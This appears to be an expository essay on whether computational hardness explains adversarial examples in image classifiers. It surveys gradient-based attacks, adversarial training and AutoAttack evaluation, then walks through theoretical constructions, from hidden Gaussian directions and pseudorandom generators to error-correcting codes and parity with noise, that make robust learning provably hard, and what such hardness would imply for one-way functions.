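# Whether Computational Hardness Explains Adversarial Examples in Image Classifiers

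## Five possible reasons why image classifiers are easy to fool

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The best ones are neural networks, which are functions with very many adjustable values (the weights) that a training procedure tunes on labelled pictures. They make few mistakes on ordinary photographs. But someone can usually make an ordinary network mislabel a photograph by altering it slightly, and the alteration can be too faint to see. An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong because someone has deliberately made a slight change to it, one that leaves its true label the same.

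Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories, labelled a picture of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted the picture's pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), people cannot tell the two versions apart.

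The shifts were not random. For each pixel value, the gradient of the network's error shows whether raising or lowering that value makes the error larger, and the attack moves every value by the same amount in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the error that training is meant to reduce, and $\varepsilon$ the size of the shift.

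Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a small shift matters because neural networks behave almost linearly. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. If the attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 values. Shifting each value by 8/255 of the brightness range moves the score by about 96 times the average weight, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

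That explains how the usual networks fail, but not why nobody has replaced them with networks that resist small changes to their inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network can represent such a robust function, but training is not guaranteed to find one. The hardness account is that efficient robust classifiers exist and the data suffice to identify them, but no efficient algorithm can find them.

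### Measuring robustness

A norm is a rule that assigns a size to a change $z$ in an image. The maximum norm, $\|z\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm, $\|z\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the change has a maximum norm of about 0.031 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.74, so a size is hard to interpret unless the norm is given. The perturbation radius is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm.

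Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every change within the perturbation radius. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, express the difference through a robust loss, which is 1 if any allowed change $z$ produces a wrong label and 0 otherwise:

$$\ell_\varepsilon(f, x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\exists\, z : \|z\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x+z) \ne y\}$$

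Robust accuracy is 1 minus the average of this loss over the data. With $\varepsilon = 0$ it reduces to clean accuracy.

The formula compares the classifier's output on the altered picture with the label of the original. This is fair only if no change within the radius alters what the picture shows. The condition fails at a large enough radius, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half the brightness range can turn every picture into the same grey square. One has to check actual pictures to find out whether it holds at 8/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10.

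Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep even this worst loss low. In practice, the procedure alternates between the two. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts each picture at a random point within the radius, takes a few steps that increase the loss, and moves the picture back to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The procedure then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked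 pictures correctly, and runs a new attack on the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Their network's clean accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of the test pictures correctly under a 20-step attack. Later methods have raised the 45.8% figure, but it was the state of the art when theorists started asking what prevented higher robust accuracy.

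Such figures can only be too high, because an attack can miss damaging changes that exist. Weak attacks have made many defences look better than they were. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated one way this happens. When a network's confidence in the correct label rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions, and the apparent robustness drops.

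Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses, a different gradient-based attack, and one that uses no gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for all but two it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported. For 13 of the classifiers, the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack then became the usual test. By the time *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) appeared, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had used it for more than 120 defended models. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which someone has proved that no allowed change can fool the classifier, so it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

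### The possibilities

In May 2018, every known method of training classifiers left them open to attack, and Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive explanations. As far as they knew, they were the first to connect adversarial examples with limits on computation. In November, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) added a fifth case that the list had missed, in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) then arranged all five as "worlds" in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. Their order amounts to asking whether a robust classifier exists, whether it runs fast, whether the data are enough to identify it, and whether training can find it.

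Perhaps no robust classifier exists. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by at most twice the perturbation radius, the picture halfway between them is within that radius of both, so any label a classifier gives it is wrong for one of them. If many such pairs existed, they would limit robust accuracy regardless of how much computing was available. Bubeck and colleagues thought this unlikely for photographs, because people seem to classify them robustly with few errors.

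Another possible reason is that robust classifiers exist, but none is efficient to run. The first list did not include this case. The November paper gives an example from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Let one class consist of $n$-bit outputs generated from seeds of $n/2$ bits, and let the other consist of truly random $n$-bit strings. There are at most $2^{n/2}$ outputs among $2^n$ possible strings, so a random string almost certainly differs from all of them in many bits. A classifier that tries every seed can therefore separate the classes even after an attacker has flipped a fixed fraction of the bits. But it has to try $2^{n/2}$ seeds for each string, and any fast classifier does barely better than random guessing. The robust classifier is easy to describe,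 so the difficulty here is running it, not finding it.

A third possible reason is a shortage of data. A robust classifier that runs quickly might exist, but finding it might require far more labelled pictures than anyone has. The number of training examples a task requires, regardless of computing time, is called its sample complexity.

According to the hardness account, a robust classifier exists, runs quickly and can be identified from the available data, but finding it takes too long. A small case shows how data can identify a classifier that is still hard to find. Suppose 1,000 bits are enough to describe any candidate classifier, so there are $2^{1000}$ candidates, and one of them is perfect. A candidate that errs on more than a tenth of inputs has a probability below 0.9 of classifying a random labelled example correctly, so about 7,000 examples rule out practically every such candidate.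 The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the obvious way to use the examples is to test the candidates one at a time, and $2^{1000}$ tests would take far longer than the age of the universe.

More generally, the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any function computed by a polynomial-size circuit, but the algorithm that achieves this takes exponential time. Whether an efficient algorithm exists depends on the task. Proving that none exists for the whole class requires assuming at least that P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Under assumptions of this kind, theorists have built artificial tasks where ordinary learning is easy but robust learning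 is intractable.

The remaining possibility is that nobody has found the right method yet. Robust classifiers would be computationally feasible to run and train, but researchers would have been using the wrong loss, the wrong kind of network or too small a network. Network size is a real concern because when Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every picture the same label, although they learned the task well when trained on unaltered pictures. This explanation is the hardest to refute by experiment, since another method might work even if every method tried so far has failed.

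These explanations are not strictly mutually exclusive, because data and computing time can substitute for each other. A search that is intractable with few examples may become easy with many. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives limits on efficient learning from NP-hardness, but those limits apply to learners that must also use few examples. A dataset that is sufficient for a learner with unlimited time can therefore be too small for any learner with a realistic time limit.

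### Senses of "hard"

A classifier is hard to run if it takes too long to label a single picture, and hard to learn if it takes too long to produce. People recognise pictures quickly, which suggests that robust classification can be efficient to run. But their speed doesn't show how much search it took, over evolution and childhood, to arrive at such a classifier.

Attacking a network can also be computationally hard, but this is separate from the difficulty of learning one. Gowal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, note that solving the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard. Yet when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Gradient steps could have missed some isolated, much worse change. Still, attacks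 succeed without exact solutions, so it would be a mistake to cite the NP-hardness result as support for the hardness account.

Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size $n$. Polynomial growth, such as $n^2$, counts as efficient, and exponential growth, such as $2^n$, as inefficient. Aaronson also raises the obvious objection that an algorithm taking $1.00000001^n$ steps is exponential but would in practice be faster than one taking $n^{10000}$ steps. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the first formula gives barely more than one step and the second gives a number with almost 35,000 digits. Theorists accept the convention because real algorithms seldom have running times like these.

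The objection is stronger for image classifiers because all CIFAR-10 images are the same size, 32 × 32 pixels. A theorem about how computation grows with image size doesn't determine how much is needed to find a robust classifier at that size. Conversely, training at that size could require more computation than anyone has available, even if the requirement grew quite slowly with the number of pixels. Degwekar and colleagues give a similar warning about their five worlds, where polynomial time is only a rough approximation of efficiency. "Robust classifiers are hard to find" can thus mean that the computation required grows very quickly with image size, or only that it is very large for the images people use now. Evidence that it is very large for current images does not yet show that it grows quickly.

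The choice of task also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says of neural networks in general that hardness results that assume nothing about the data show that a class of functions can encode cryptographic problems. It adds that these results are no substitute for studying natural data.

The five explanations predict different results on real images, but a single observation will rarely decide between them. For example, a jump in robust accuracy after a much larger training run would be consistent with a shortage of data if the run also used more images, and with a poor earlier method if it did not.

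| Possibility | An observation that would count for it | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Many pictures of different classes lie within twice the perturbation radius of each other | People label nearly all attacked pictures correctly |
| One exists, but none is efficient to run | Robust accuracy improves only with enormous computation for each picture | People label attacked pictures correctly at a glance |
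| An efficient one exists, but identifying it takes too much data | Robust accuracy is high on training pictures, low on test pictures, and the gap closes as pictures are added | Robust accuracy stays low with an almost unlimited supply of fresh pictures |
| The data suffice, but finding it is computationally intractable | With ample data, the cost of robust training grows exponentially with picture size for every method tried | An affordable training method reaches human-level robust accuracy, and its cost grows slowly with picture size |
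| Nobody has found the right method yet | A new loss or network design raises robust accuracy sharply with the same data and computation | A proof, under standard assumptions, that every efficient algorithm fails on data with the structure of photographs |

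## Tasks on which robust learning is provably hard

In 2018 and 2019, theorists built artificial tasks, none involving images, which show that computational hardness could in principle explain adversarial examples. On each task, either a broad family of algorithms cannot efficiently find a robust classifier, or finding one efficiently would refute a standard assumption in cryptography or learning theory.

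### Two classes that differ only along secret directions

Bubeck and colleagues published the first such task in May 2018. Each example is a point in $d$-dimensional space. Both classes follow the standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) except along a small number $k$ of secret directions, where one class follows a distribution $A$ and the other a distribution $B$. Simple averages are the same for $A$, $B$ and the Gaussian, but a value drawn from $A$ is hardly ever close to a value drawn from $B$.

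These averages are called moments, and the $j$-th moment of a distribution is the average of $x^j$. In the simplest example, $A$ takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. $B$ takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each.

| Moment | Gaussian | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4th | 3 | 1 | 3 |
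| 6th | 15 | 1 | 9 |

Up to the third moment the two are identical, although every value of $A$ is at least 0.73 away from every value of $B$.

To match more moments, Bubeck and colleagues used more values, which they took from the zeros of the Hermite polynomials, a standard sequence in numerical integration. With suitable probabilities, the zeros of the $m$-th polynomial match the first $2m-1$ moments of the Gaussian. They let $A$ use the zeros of one polynomial and $B$ those of the next, and proved that the two sets of values stay at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{m}$ apart. They then added Gaussian noise of variance about $1/m^2$ to each value. The noise is narrow compared with the gap, so the classes almost never overlap.

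One secret direction would give poor robustness, because the gap shrinks as $m$ grows. With $k$ directions, the gaps add up. A classifier that knows the directions can measure an example along each one and check whether at least 90% of the measurements lie near the values of $A$. Examples that pass this check differ from those that pass the corresponding check for $B$ along at least 80% of the secret directions, so the Euclidean distance between them is at least of order $\sqrt{k/m}$. We can choose the parameters to make this distance any constant, provided $d$ is large enough. The distance is still small compared with the length of the examples, which is about $\sqrt{d}$.

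### Why averages do not reveal the directions

The hardness proof applies to the statistical query model. In this model, the learner submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives its average over each class, with an error of up to $\tau$, but never sees individual examples. The model covers stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, because that method needs only the average gradient of the loss. It also covers logistic regression and support vector machines. A learner that does see individual examples can simulate $T$ queries of precision $\tau$ with roughly $T/\tau^2$ of them.

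A calculation with the small version of $A$ and $B$ shows what such a learner is up against. Suppose there is a single secret direction in 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has values. Along the secret direction the fourth moments are 1 and 3, and a few hundred examples would tell the classes apart. But a learner who doesn't know the direction has to guess one, and a random direction typically has an overlap of only $c = 1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$ with the secret one. Along the guessed direction, $B$ still has a fourth moment of 3, and that of $A$ is

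$$3 - 2c^4 \approx 3 - 0.0000002.$$

The learner would need about $2 \times 10^{15}$ examples to distinguish this difference from sampling noise. If the first $m$ moments match, the difference is of order $c^{m+1}$ or smaller, so each additional matched moment makes it harder to detect. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Bounded Covariance GMMs* (2023) states the general principle that matching $t$ moments in a hidden direction or subspace gives a statistical query learner a complexity of $d^{\Omega(t)}$, that is, $d$ raised to a power proportional to $t$. Theorists have since applied this principle to many other problems.

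A cleverer query might test many directions at once, and most of the proof goes into excluding that. Bubeck and colleagues took a very large family of candidate subspaces (sets of secret directions), any two of which are nearly perpendicular. For two candidates with densities $P_1$ and $P_2$, they measured how far the deviations from the Gaussian density $P$ go together:

$$\chi(P_1, P_2) = \int \frac{P_1(x)\,P_2(x)}{P(x)}\,dx - 1.$$

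They expanded this quantity in powers of the overlap between the subspaces. The matched moments cancel all the low-order terms, leaving only a tiny remainder. If the deviations of different candidates are almost uncorrelated, a single query can detect only a small fraction of them. For all the others, the plain Gaussian average is an acceptable answer for both classes, and the learner gains no information from it. Each query thus eliminates few of the $2^{d^{c'}}$ candidates, where $c' > 0$ is some constant.

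By the theorem, a learner needs $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ queries, even if each answer is accurate to within $2^{-d^{\Omega(\gamma)}}$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant that also sets the robustness. A polynomial number of examples cannot give averages that precise. A learner with unlimited time needs only about $d$ examples.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it establishes little about any particular value of $d$. With the overlap used in the proof, $d^{-0.49}$, the exponent $d^{c'}$ is at most about $d^{0.02}$, ignoring constant factors, which is 1.2 for $d = 3{,}072$. This low value doesn't show that the task is easy at that size, because a proof that allowed more overlap would give a larger exponent.

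### A coordinate that gives the label away

So far the task is hard to learn even without an attacker, which makes it a poor model of adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues made ordinary learning easy by putting one extra coordinate in front of each example, set to 0 for the first class and to a small number $\rho$ for the second.

Take $\rho = 0.1$, let the rest of each example have just two coordinates, and let the secret direction be (0.6, 0.8). Here is one example from each class:

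- class 0, which follows $A$: (0, 0.2, 1.1)
- class 1, which follows $B$: (0.1, −0.4, 0.3)

An ordinary learner quickly finds the rule "class 1 if the first coordinate exceeds 0.05", which classifies every unaltered example correctly. But the rule can fail if an attacker may make changes of Euclidean length up to 0.2. Subtracting 0.1 from the first coordinate of the second example gives (0, −0.4, 0.3), which the rule misclassifies as class 0.

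A classifier given the secret direction ignores the first coordinate and computes 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0. Zero is a value of $B$, so the classifier outputs "class 1". For the other example it computes 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1, a value of $A$. No change shorter than 0.36 can make it misclassify either example, because such a change moves the result by less than half the gap of 0.73. With only two remaining coordinates, a learner could find the secret direction by trying different angles, but in thousands of dimensions it faces the problem described in the previous section.

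Once the attacker can erase the cue, robust classification is at least as hard as learning the two classes without it. The theorem therefore covers every perturbation radius above $\rho$, which can be arbitrarily small. No efficient statistical query learner can achieve robust accuracy even slightly better than guessing. The Hadamard transform, a fixed mixing of the coordinates, extends the result to the maximum norm.

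### Algorithms that do more than average

Some algorithms fall outside the statistical query model, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which compares a new example with individual stored ones. Bubeck and colleagues expected it to fail too, because a point's distances to the stored examples have nearly the same distribution for each class. They believed their task was hard for every algorithm but could not prove it. The very few problems known to be exponentially hard for statistical queries yet solvable in polynomial time all involved linear equations over finite fields. They wrote that a fast algorithm for such a problem with real numbers would be a remarkable breakthrough.

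Three years later, *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021) gave a fast algorithm for a closely related task. The algorithm finds a single hidden direction when the distribution along that direction is discrete or nearly so, like $A$ and $B$ before the blurring. It uses lattice basis reduction, which searches for small whole-number combinations of vectors and so can exploit exact regularities that averages miss. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) then proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm succeeds on such discrete distributions, so lattice methods outperform all of them there.

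The blurring matters because, according to *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023), lattice methods are not believed to work under noise that shrinks only polynomially with the dimension, and the noise in the 2018 task is of this kind. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) shows that for a single hidden direction, sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family based on convex optimization, also fail up to a certain level of complexity unless they have a very large number of examples. That number grows roughly as $n^{j/2}$, where $n$ is the dimension and the $j$-th moment is the first that differs from the Gaussian's. The belief in general hardness therefore still looks reasonable, but the argument that the statistical query model covers almost all algorithms is weaker than it was in 2018.

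### A random-looking string with a secret key

In November 2018, Bubeck and colleagues built a task that is hard for every polynomial-time algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. As in their simpler example, the learner has to tell truly random strings of bits from the output of a pseudorandom generator. But this generator has a secret key that makes its output quick to recognize.

The generator is the one by Blum, Blum and Shub. It uses a number $N$ that is the product of two large primes, each of which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The generator starts from a number that is a square modulo $N$ (the remainder of some square number after division by $N$). It then repeatedly takes the square root modulo $N$ that is itself a square, each time outputting 1 if the root is odd and 0 if it is even.

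With primes 7 and 11, $N$ is 77. Starting from 4, the next number is 9, because 9² = 81 = 77 + 4. The numbers after that are 25, 16 and 4 again, so the output is 1, 1, 0, 0. Anyone who knows the two primes can find the roots by working with each prime separately. The right root of 4 leaves remainder 2 on division by 7 and remainder 9 on division by 11, and 9 is the only number below 77 that fits both. For large $N$, nobody knows an efficient way to find the roots without the primes.

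Strings in the generator's class contain the starting number followed by the output bits. A classifier that has the primes recomputes the bits and checks whether they agree. If the quadratic residuosity assumption holds, every polynomial-time learner without the primes is close to chance on some task in the family. The assumption is, roughly, that squares modulo $N$ are hard to recognize without knowing the factors of $N$. The task needs only about as many examples as there are bits in the key. As before, an extra coordinate reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning trivial.

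Bubeck and colleagues claimed that this task has an efficient classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves. Degwekar and colleagues found in 2019 that the claim was not justified. A classifier with that much tolerance exists, but it has to search through all the generator's strings. The classifier that uses the primes is efficient, but it needs an intact string, because the recomputed bits no longer match if an attacker flips one bit of the starting number.

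The known repair is to undo every possible set of flips in turn and test each result with the key. For a string of 1,000 bits, one flip requires about 1,000 tests, three require about 170 million, and ten require more than $10^{23}$. The method is efficient only if the number of flips stays constant as the string gets longer. No one knows whether a better method exists. Degwekar and colleagues connect this question to an old open problem in computational number theory: whether the primes still help to recognize the generator's output after the one complete number it contains is removed.

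The task therefore supports the hardness account only for attackers who can flip just a few bits. For stronger attackers, there may be no robust classifier that runs efficiently, which is a different explanation of adversarial examples. The conference version by Bubeck and colleagues, which combines both of their tasks, describes them in its abstract as "information theoretically easy to learn robustly for large perturbations". The correction concerns the classifier's speed, so it doesn't affect that wording.

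### Repairing the task with error-correcting codes

Degwekar and colleagues also built a task with an efficient classifier that tolerates many flips. The task uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which turns a string $x$ into a single bit using a secret key $k$. Each bit looks like an independent coin toss to anyone without the key, even if they know the bits for many other strings.

The underlying hard problem comes from Kearns and Valiant. Examples of class 0 have the form $(x, F_k(x))$, and examples of class 1 have the form $(x, 1 - F_k(x))$, so telling them apart amounts to predicting $F_k(x)$. If $x$ has 128 bits, a million training examples cover only a million of the roughly $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible strings, so a test string is almost always new. However, the examples still identify the key $k$ because it is short.

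This classifier is efficient but fragile, since flipping the last bit turns an example of one class into an example of the other. Degwekar and colleagues removed the fragility by encoding each example with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can restore the original after some of them have changed. Then they put the label in front:

$$D_0 = \big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x, F_k(x))\big), \qquad D_1 = \big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x, 1 - F_k(x))\big).$$

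An ordinary learner reads the first bit. The robust classifier discards that bit, decodes the rest, computes $F_k(x)$ with the key and compares the result with the decoded string. This works after any $m/8$ flips in an $m$-bit encoded string, such as 1,000 flips in 8,000 bits. Better codes would allow flips in nearly a quarter of the bits, and a further refinement would allow nearly half.

The attacker only has to set the first bit to 0. After that, any efficiently learned classifier that did noticeably better than chance would be predicting the pseudorandom function, which is impossible by assumption. The assumption is also weaker than before. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, that is, functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs, and most of cryptography would collapse without them. (Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that hard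 tasks of this kind imply one-way functions.)

### Starting from any hard learning problem

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) give the construction that needs the fewest assumptions. They assume only that some ordinary learning problem is hard, and convert that problem into one that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly.

The conversion repeats each bit of the original input $2k+1$ times in a row and adds the label at the end. With $k = 1$, the input 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. An attacker who can flip $k$ bits can change the label bit but not the majority in any block. A classifier that takes the majority of each block and then solves the original problem on the result is therefore robust.

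Now suppose someone had an efficient robust learner for the converted problem. They could use it to solve the original problem as follows:

1. Take labelled examples of the original problem, copy their bits and append their labels.
2. Run the robust learner on the result to get a classifier.
3. To classify a new input, copy its bits, append a random bit where the label should be, and apply the classifier.

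The random bit will be wrong about half the time, but a robust classifier still gives the right answer because an attacker could have made the same change. With an efficient robust learner, the procedure would efficiently solve a problem assumed to be hard, so no such learner exists.

Copying makes the inputs much longer than necessary. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the converted inputs have 21,001 bits, of which the attacker may flip ten. Gourdeau and colleagues note that a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, would need only about 1,100 bits to handle the same ten flips. Their proof also works if the learner can obtain the labels of inputs it chooses, provided the original problem remains hard with that access.

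The original problem must be hard whatever form the learned classifier takes. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, early hardness results often ruled out only learners that had to express their answer in a prescribed form, so those results would not be enough here. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a suitable problem, learning intersections of halfspaces. A halfspace classifier answers "yes" to all points on one side of a flat boundary, and an intersection of halfspaces answers "yes" only if all of its halfspaces do. For every constant $\epsilon > 0$, intersections of $n^{\epsilon}$ halfspaces are hard to learn in any form, under assumptions about lattice problems from cryptography. A network with two layers of threshold units can compute these intersections, and three layers are enough for the robust version because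 a threshold unit can also take a majority vote. A small network can therefore represent the robust classifier even though no efficient algorithm finds it, so using a larger network would not remove the obstacle.

Gourdeau and colleagues' assumption is slightly weaker than the existence of one-way functions, which implies it but is thought not to follow from it. Their conclusion is also weaker, because a class of problems is hard to learn if every efficient learner fails on some member of the class, possibly a different one for each learner. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* points out that cryptographic assumptions also provide a way to draw problems at random so that a typical one is hard. In the task with the pseudorandom function, a randomly chosen key is enough to make any efficient learner fail.

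### Where the difficulty comes from

Each of the four tasks adds an easy but fragile cue to a problem that is already hard to learn without an attacker. Deleting the cue from the training and test examples would leave every efficient learner with the same difficulty. The attacker matters little, because the same move, erasing the cue, works against every classifier and requires no knowledge of its weights. Degwekar and colleagues say the hardness of their own task comes from the pseudorandom function, not from the perturbations.

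They also built tasks where this is not true, based on a problem called learning parity with noise. One class consists of bit strings that satisfy a secret set of parity checks, each of which requires a certain group of bits to contain an even number of ones. The other class consists of such strings with every bit reversed. There is no separate label bit. A learner can use linear algebra on unaltered examples to find checks that separate the classes perfectly. But these checks typically involve about half of all the bits, so a few dozen random flips make their results worthless.

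The robust classifier uses a secret set of parity checks, each involving only a few bits. Suppose the strings have 7,200 bits, there are 900 secret checks on nine bits each, and an attacker can flip 30 bits. Before the attack, a string of the first class has an even number of ones in every check, so it passes them all. Strings of the second class have every bit reversed, which makes those numbers odd, so they fail all 900. If each bit belongs to at most nine checks, as it almost always does in this construction for long strings, the attacker can change the results of at most 270 checks. A string of the first class then fails at most 270 checks, and one of the second class fails at least 630, so the classifier can still tell them apart. Under the parity-with-noise assumption, no efficient learner can do better than chance once random flips have been added. The perturbations themselves can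 therefore create the difficulty, though the number of flips tolerated is much smaller than with error-correcting codes and grows only as the square root of the string's length.

Whether this can also happen with more regular data is partly open. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) discusses Gaussian inputs. If small changes to the input rarely alter a function's value, few inputs lie near the boundary between its classes, and this makes the function efficient to learn from Gaussian data, even with noisy labels. This result doesn't apply to the hidden-direction task, because its inputs cluster around particular values along the secret directions. The learned classifier is about as accurate on unaltered inputs as the best robust one, but it need not be robust. The paper leaves open whether there are classes of robust functions for which efficient algorithms can find accurate classifiers,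 but none that are also robust. If there are, robust learning can be hard on Gaussian data even though ordinary learning is easy and nobody has planted a cue.

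## Whether image classification resembles the provably hard tasks

Robust learning is provably intractable for the artificial tasks, but classifying photographs may be nothing like them. Bubeck and colleagues called whether robust learning is also hard for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis. They added that the question is difficult even to state, because the idea of a natural distribution is "fuzzy" and researchers do not agree on what one would look like for images.

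### Stating the question for photographs

In learning theory, a hard task is a family of problems. The hidden-direction task has one problem for each possible set of secret directions, and the learner must be able to handle any of them. Sorting photographs into ten classes is a single problem. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a single problem, then so does a trivial fast "learner", a program that ignores the training data and prints the classifier's weights, which are stored inside it. Perhaps nobody knows how to write this program, but no theorem can rule it out if the classifier exists.

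Anyone who wants to prove hardness therefore has to place photographs in a family of distributions. One candidate is all distributions that neural networks of a certain size can generate from random inputs. Bubeck and colleagues used such families when they estimated how many examples robust learning needs. However, networks large enough to generate photographs could presumably also compute pseudorandom functions and error-correcting codes. The family would then contain the artificial tasks and be hard for reasons unrelated to pictures. A much narrower family, such as drawings of a few simple shapes, might be easy for reasons that don't apply to photographs. With any family, someone would still have to argue that the distribution of photographs is a typical member.

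### From a hard task to one-way functions

Degwekar and colleagues came at the problem from the other side and asked what else would be true if a natural task were hard. Take a task with two classes, say cats and dogs, and suppose that:

- a robust classifier exists that labels at least 90% of the examples in each class correctly under every change within the radius
- a single efficient attacker can alter the examples so that no efficiently learned classifier gets more than 60% of them right.

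They proved that one-way functions then exist.

The proof compares the attacked cats with the attacked dogs. The robust classifier predicts "dog" for at least 90% of the attacked dogs and at most 10% of the attacked cats, so the two collections are very different. Yet a learned classifier with 60% accuracy predicts "dog" only 20 percentage points more often for dogs than for cats. A standard result in cryptography turns two such collections into a one-way function, provided a fast program can generate both. Roughly, the function quickly turns random input bits into a training set and one attacked example, and outputs them without the example's label. But anyone who could work back from the output to suitable input bits would usually recover the label too, and so classify the example.

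The proof does not require exact percentages, only that the square of the larger difference exceed the smaller one. If the robust classifier is right 95% of the time and wrong 5%, the larger difference is 0.9 and its square is 0.81. The proof would then work if no efficient learner were right more than 90% of the time, a difference of 0.8. The theorem therefore also covers tasks on which learners do much better than chance, as adversarially trained networks do on photographs.

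Under further conditions, the same ingredients give a weak form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. To send one bit, the sender takes a fresh picture of a cat or a dog and lets the attacker alter it. The recipient reads the bit with the robust classifier. This requires a way to generate fresh examples and a recipient who can create the task together with its robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues note that the recipient may be unable to do this when the task occurs naturally. With photographs, if human vision is robust, anyone who can see could also read the bit.

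Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if natural tasks, such as classifying images, produced public-key encryption or even one-way functions. They therefore suggest a possible optimistic interpretation, in which an efficient algorithm can find robust classifiers for natural tasks whenever they exist, and "we just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet".

### One attacker for every learner

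They caution that the theorem uses a strong definition of hardness, under which a single efficient attacker must defeat every learner. The artificial tasks meet this definition, since erasing the cue (or adding random noise) works against any classifier. Attacks on image networks usually depend on the particular network under attack. PGD, for example, follows that network's gradients.

Degwekar and colleagues also considered a weaker definition, in which the attacker may query the classifier before choosing a change. They do not know how to build one-way functions from it. For any time limit $T$, one can construct a single attacker that defeats all learners running within that limit, but the attacker's running time is polynomial in $T$ and may exceed $T$. A one-way function must be quick to compute but resist inverters that run for much longer, so this attacker is too slow to build one from.

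Against one fixed attacker, a learner can run the attack on its own training photographs and then learn to classify the altered pictures, which is an ordinary learning problem. Neural networks tend to be good at such problems, so photographs probably don't meet the strong definition. If robust image classifiers are hard to find, it is more likely because attackers adapt to each new network. In that case, the hardness account could be true without having any consequences for cryptography.

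### How surprising one-way functions would be

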